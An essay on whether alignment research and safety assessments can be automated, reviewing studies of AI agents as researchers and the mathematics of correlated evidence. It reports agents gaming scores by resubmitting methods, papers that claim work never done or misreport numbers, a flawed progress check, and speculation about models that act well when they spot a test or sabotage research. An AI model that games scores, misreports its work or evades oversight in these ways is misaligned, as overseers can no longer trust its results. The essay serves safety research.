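Once someone has decided how much risk is tolerable, whether an AI model is safe to release is a factual question, so it is an easier kind of question than whether to eat meat. But the most informative test is also the most dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill someone, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not show how patients will respond.

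Griffin thinks people who try to make models more capable face a milder version of this trade-off. A developer who wants a model that earns money could let it trade with pretend money, then real money, and then run a company. Each step gives more direct evidence, and the developer mostly risks money and legal trouble. There may be no such steps for finding out whether a very powerful model would turn against people.

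Developers put models in staged situations, look at their internal numbers, and judge what the results imply. They can easily miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reconstructed the behaviours behind a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Today's safety tests do not look for most of those behaviours, and would probably have missed them anyway, because skilled people have to build each scenario by hand. An automated method brought out the same behaviours when given short descriptions of them, though it needed a lot of computing power. Machines can therefore already help find a fault once somebody has described it.

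### How an assessment could be wrong without sabotage

Many researchers hope to hand much more of this work to agents. Bowkis and colleagues describe a typical plan for automating alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers first establish that their current agent is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Copies of that agent then help people assess a slightly more capable model. If the new model passes, it helps assess its successor, and so on. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming.

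Their case against relying on this plan has six steps:

1. A developer needs an assessment that shows a low risk and is calibrated, so that the stated risk matches the real one.
2. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which people judge badly. Someone has to decide what the test results imply about behaviour after release, and someone has to combine many results that may share a flaw.
3. Assessments will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents write them.
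4. Agents' errors are likely to be harder to find than people's.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, a developer may discover the error only after releasing a dangerous model.
6. Agents must therefore do these tasks well the first time, and training them on human approval won't achieve that, because people approve of wrong answers.

The remaining options are to train on easier tasks and hope the training transfers, or to help people judge better. Bowkis and colleagues think both have serious unsolved problems.

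The argument holds even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent runs 50 honesty tests, reports every result accurately, and concludes that the model will be honest after release. That conclusion may still be wrong if the model can tell a test from real use. Reviewers who also overlook this possibility will approve the report.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found a simpler example when they asked agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, planned to test four mathematical methods in two settings each, but its launch program included them in only one. The agent then checked its progress against the program's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

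Bowkis and colleagues show how serious errors could survive, but they don't estimate how often they would. Much of their argument depends on the claim that human judgement of these tasks is systematically flawed. They support it with historical cases such as the aether, and with the weaker record of self-correction in fields such as psychology, where researchers struggle to test hypotheses conclusively. This evidence makes the claim plausible for AI safety, which has a short history and few settled questions, but it doesn't measure how flawed human judgement is in that field.

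### Why agents' errors might be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think AI agents' errors would be harder to find than people's. The best supported is optimisation pressure, because training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, as it did in Wen's experiment.

Agents' work is also more correlated than people's, because if one copy of a model misses a flaw, the other copies will probably miss it too.

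Agents can also produce more research than people can read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the developers of ScientistTwo, an automated research system, generated 86 papers and assessed them mainly with AI reviewers, while human reviewers read only 33. A larger set of studies also contains more hidden connections between them, which makes it harder to tell how much evidence they provide together.

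The remaining reasons are more speculative. Agents may make mistakes so unlike ours that reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might save a test of scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the name and behave well. Lastly, the methods that make a far more intelligent system safe may rest on arguments that nobody can follow or check for errors.

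Human reviewers set a low standard for comparison, however. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that they miss most of the errors that experimenters insert into papers, agree with one another only weakly, and improve little with training. Agents can also run checks that human reviewers rarely do. Agents' research could therefore contain fewer errors in total, even if each one is harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that agents' research could contain more errors than human research after people have reviewed both.

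### When ten studies count as one

Combining results is the task on which the numbers can mislead most. Suppose we think a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Ten studies then examine it, and each gives a favourable result 90% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it is not. A favourable result is three times as likely from a safe model, so it multiplies the odds of safety by 3. If all ten are favourable and the studies are independent, the odds become

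3 × 3 × … × 3 (ten times) = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose that all ten results depend entirely on one shared assumption, so that if one study comes out favourable, the other nine must too. The ten studies are then one piece of evidence, and the odds that the model is safe are only 3 to 1. The chance that it is unsafe is 25%, not 1 in 59,000, even though no study contains a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. Real studies will usually fall between the extremes, since each adds some evidence of its own. Let a be the chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and suppose that an unsafe model would then pass the studies as often as a safe one. After n favourable results, the odds of safety are

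1 ÷ (a + (1 − a)/3ⁿ) to 1

| Favourable studies | Independent | 1% chance that the shared assumption is wrong | 10% chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 71 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If there is a 1% chance that the assumption the studies share is wrong, no number of them can raise the odds above 100 to 1. A developer would learn more from one study that tests the assumption than from a thousand that rely on it.

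Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers' use of the same technique. Others may appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few key studies, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice. Engineers who assess the safety of other systems have proposed drawing networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, though a network can include only the connections that somebody has noticed.

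### Starting with the research that people can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), is more hopeful. He sorts research into three kinds by how people check it. In the first, they only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, people argue about what an experiment means, but further experiments or proofs help settle the argument. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways.

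Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, then have the AI agents run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging conceptual research. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They could also hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed.

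He adds that the agents need only match the best human researchers, which makes their work easier to judge than a superintelligence's would be. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the same problem in fields such as medicine.

People can judge an answer partly by what they know of its source. A detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi believes it partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent one that good. The same story from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence, because a superintelligence could invent it. According to Carlsmith, people could gather evidence about a model by studying how it behaves on easier tasks and by examining its internal workings.

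Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment will always be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this same step, and they and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how far experiments can improve that judgement. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances, but most of his analysis assumes that the agents are not scheming. A scheming agent could sabotage its research or hold back its best work.

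Griffin's point about dangerous tests is the main objection to this plan. Agents can run any number of experiments on today's models, but the developer wants to know whether a stronger one is safe, and the experiment that would answer that is releasing it. Griffin thinks the dispute depends on how well lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. One reader replied that a sudden break seems unlikely because progress has been continuous, with small gaps between models.

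Small gaps make each assessment easier, but the plan needs many assessments. If each one has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 20 assessments is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

### What automated researchers did with a score and without one

Two studies from 2026 show how much a reliable score matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models. The faults included flattering users, lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Most of the work was done at Anthropic. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes and received a score.

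The score came from three to five public tests per fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how far training had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They then took the geometric mean, so the agents had to find methods that helped on every test. A method that closed half the gap on each of three tests would score 50%, but one that closed 75% on two of them and nothing on the third would score 0.

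The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the best-scoring methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for a trial on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, worked as well. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because each person had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

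Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The final check for cheating also used Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have overlooked tricks that this model tends to miss.

People chose the faults and the tests before the agents started. When the agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not generalise. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to worry about faults that have no test yet. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

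In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on questions that had no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data a model works on has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if they had been submitted to a leading conference.

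The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

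Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why their results differed. Chen's agents could try something, see the score and try again, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea deserved a better test. The standards also differed, since improving a small model is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference.

### What two case studies can show

Two failures show that an agent with ample time and money can do the technical work of research and still fail at the research, and they show in detail how it failed. They are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. If agents succeeded on half of all such questions, two attempts would both fail 25% of the time. With a 75% success rate, both would still fail about 6% of the time.

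The graders knew a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the scores were not close to acceptance, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had many of the same weaknesses.

The experts noticed these failures easily, so the study is good evidence that agents lacked research judgement but weak evidence that their errors would escape notice. The danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe grows when agents' papers are good enough to pass expert review.

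Lee's study is larger and includes newer models. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished research directions and listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet, which the agents could see. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they did not match their own code, reported numbers that contradicted the records, or claimed work the agent had never done.

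Newer models did better. None of the papers by Claude Opus 4.8 passed the integrity check, while 11 of the 15 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did. Four of Astra's papers met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success. But Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and the scientists did not grade any. Requiring a paper to meet every condition is also a strict test.

### Testing agents where somebody knows the answer

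Bowkis and colleagues propose replaying finished research projects that are newer than a model's training data, because these contain hard judgements with known answers. Researchers would collect a project's meeting notes, drafts and code, give an agent the record up to a certain point, and compare the agent's next steps with what the human team did. Using older models, whose training data ends earlier, would make more projects available.

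A replay could test the kinds of decisions Kirgis's agents got wrong, such as whether to abandon an idea after one small experiment. It could also cover hundreds of decisions instead of two papers. But if the human team made a mistake that nobody has noticed, the test would penalise an agent for avoiding it.

The other proposals also have gaps:

| Proposed test | Known answer | What it would leave open |
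|---|---|---|
| Agents forecast groups of related events | What happened | Whether they would notice a flaw that several studies share |
| People who are not experts solve finished research problems with agents' help, in differently organised teams | The established result | Problems that defeat the experts too |
| One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team uses agents to find them | The hidden errors | Errors that nobody thought to hide |
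| An agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies, and another agent uses them to predict the original conclusions | The original conclusions | Whether those conclusions were right |

Forecasting related events tests the skill needed for the ten safety studies. Suppose an agent gives a party a 90% chance of winning each of ten neighbouring districts. If the results were independent, the chance of winning all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But a national swing would affect every district, so the chance of winning all ten is higher, and so is the chance of losing several together. After enough elections, the agents' scores would show which of them allow for such swings.
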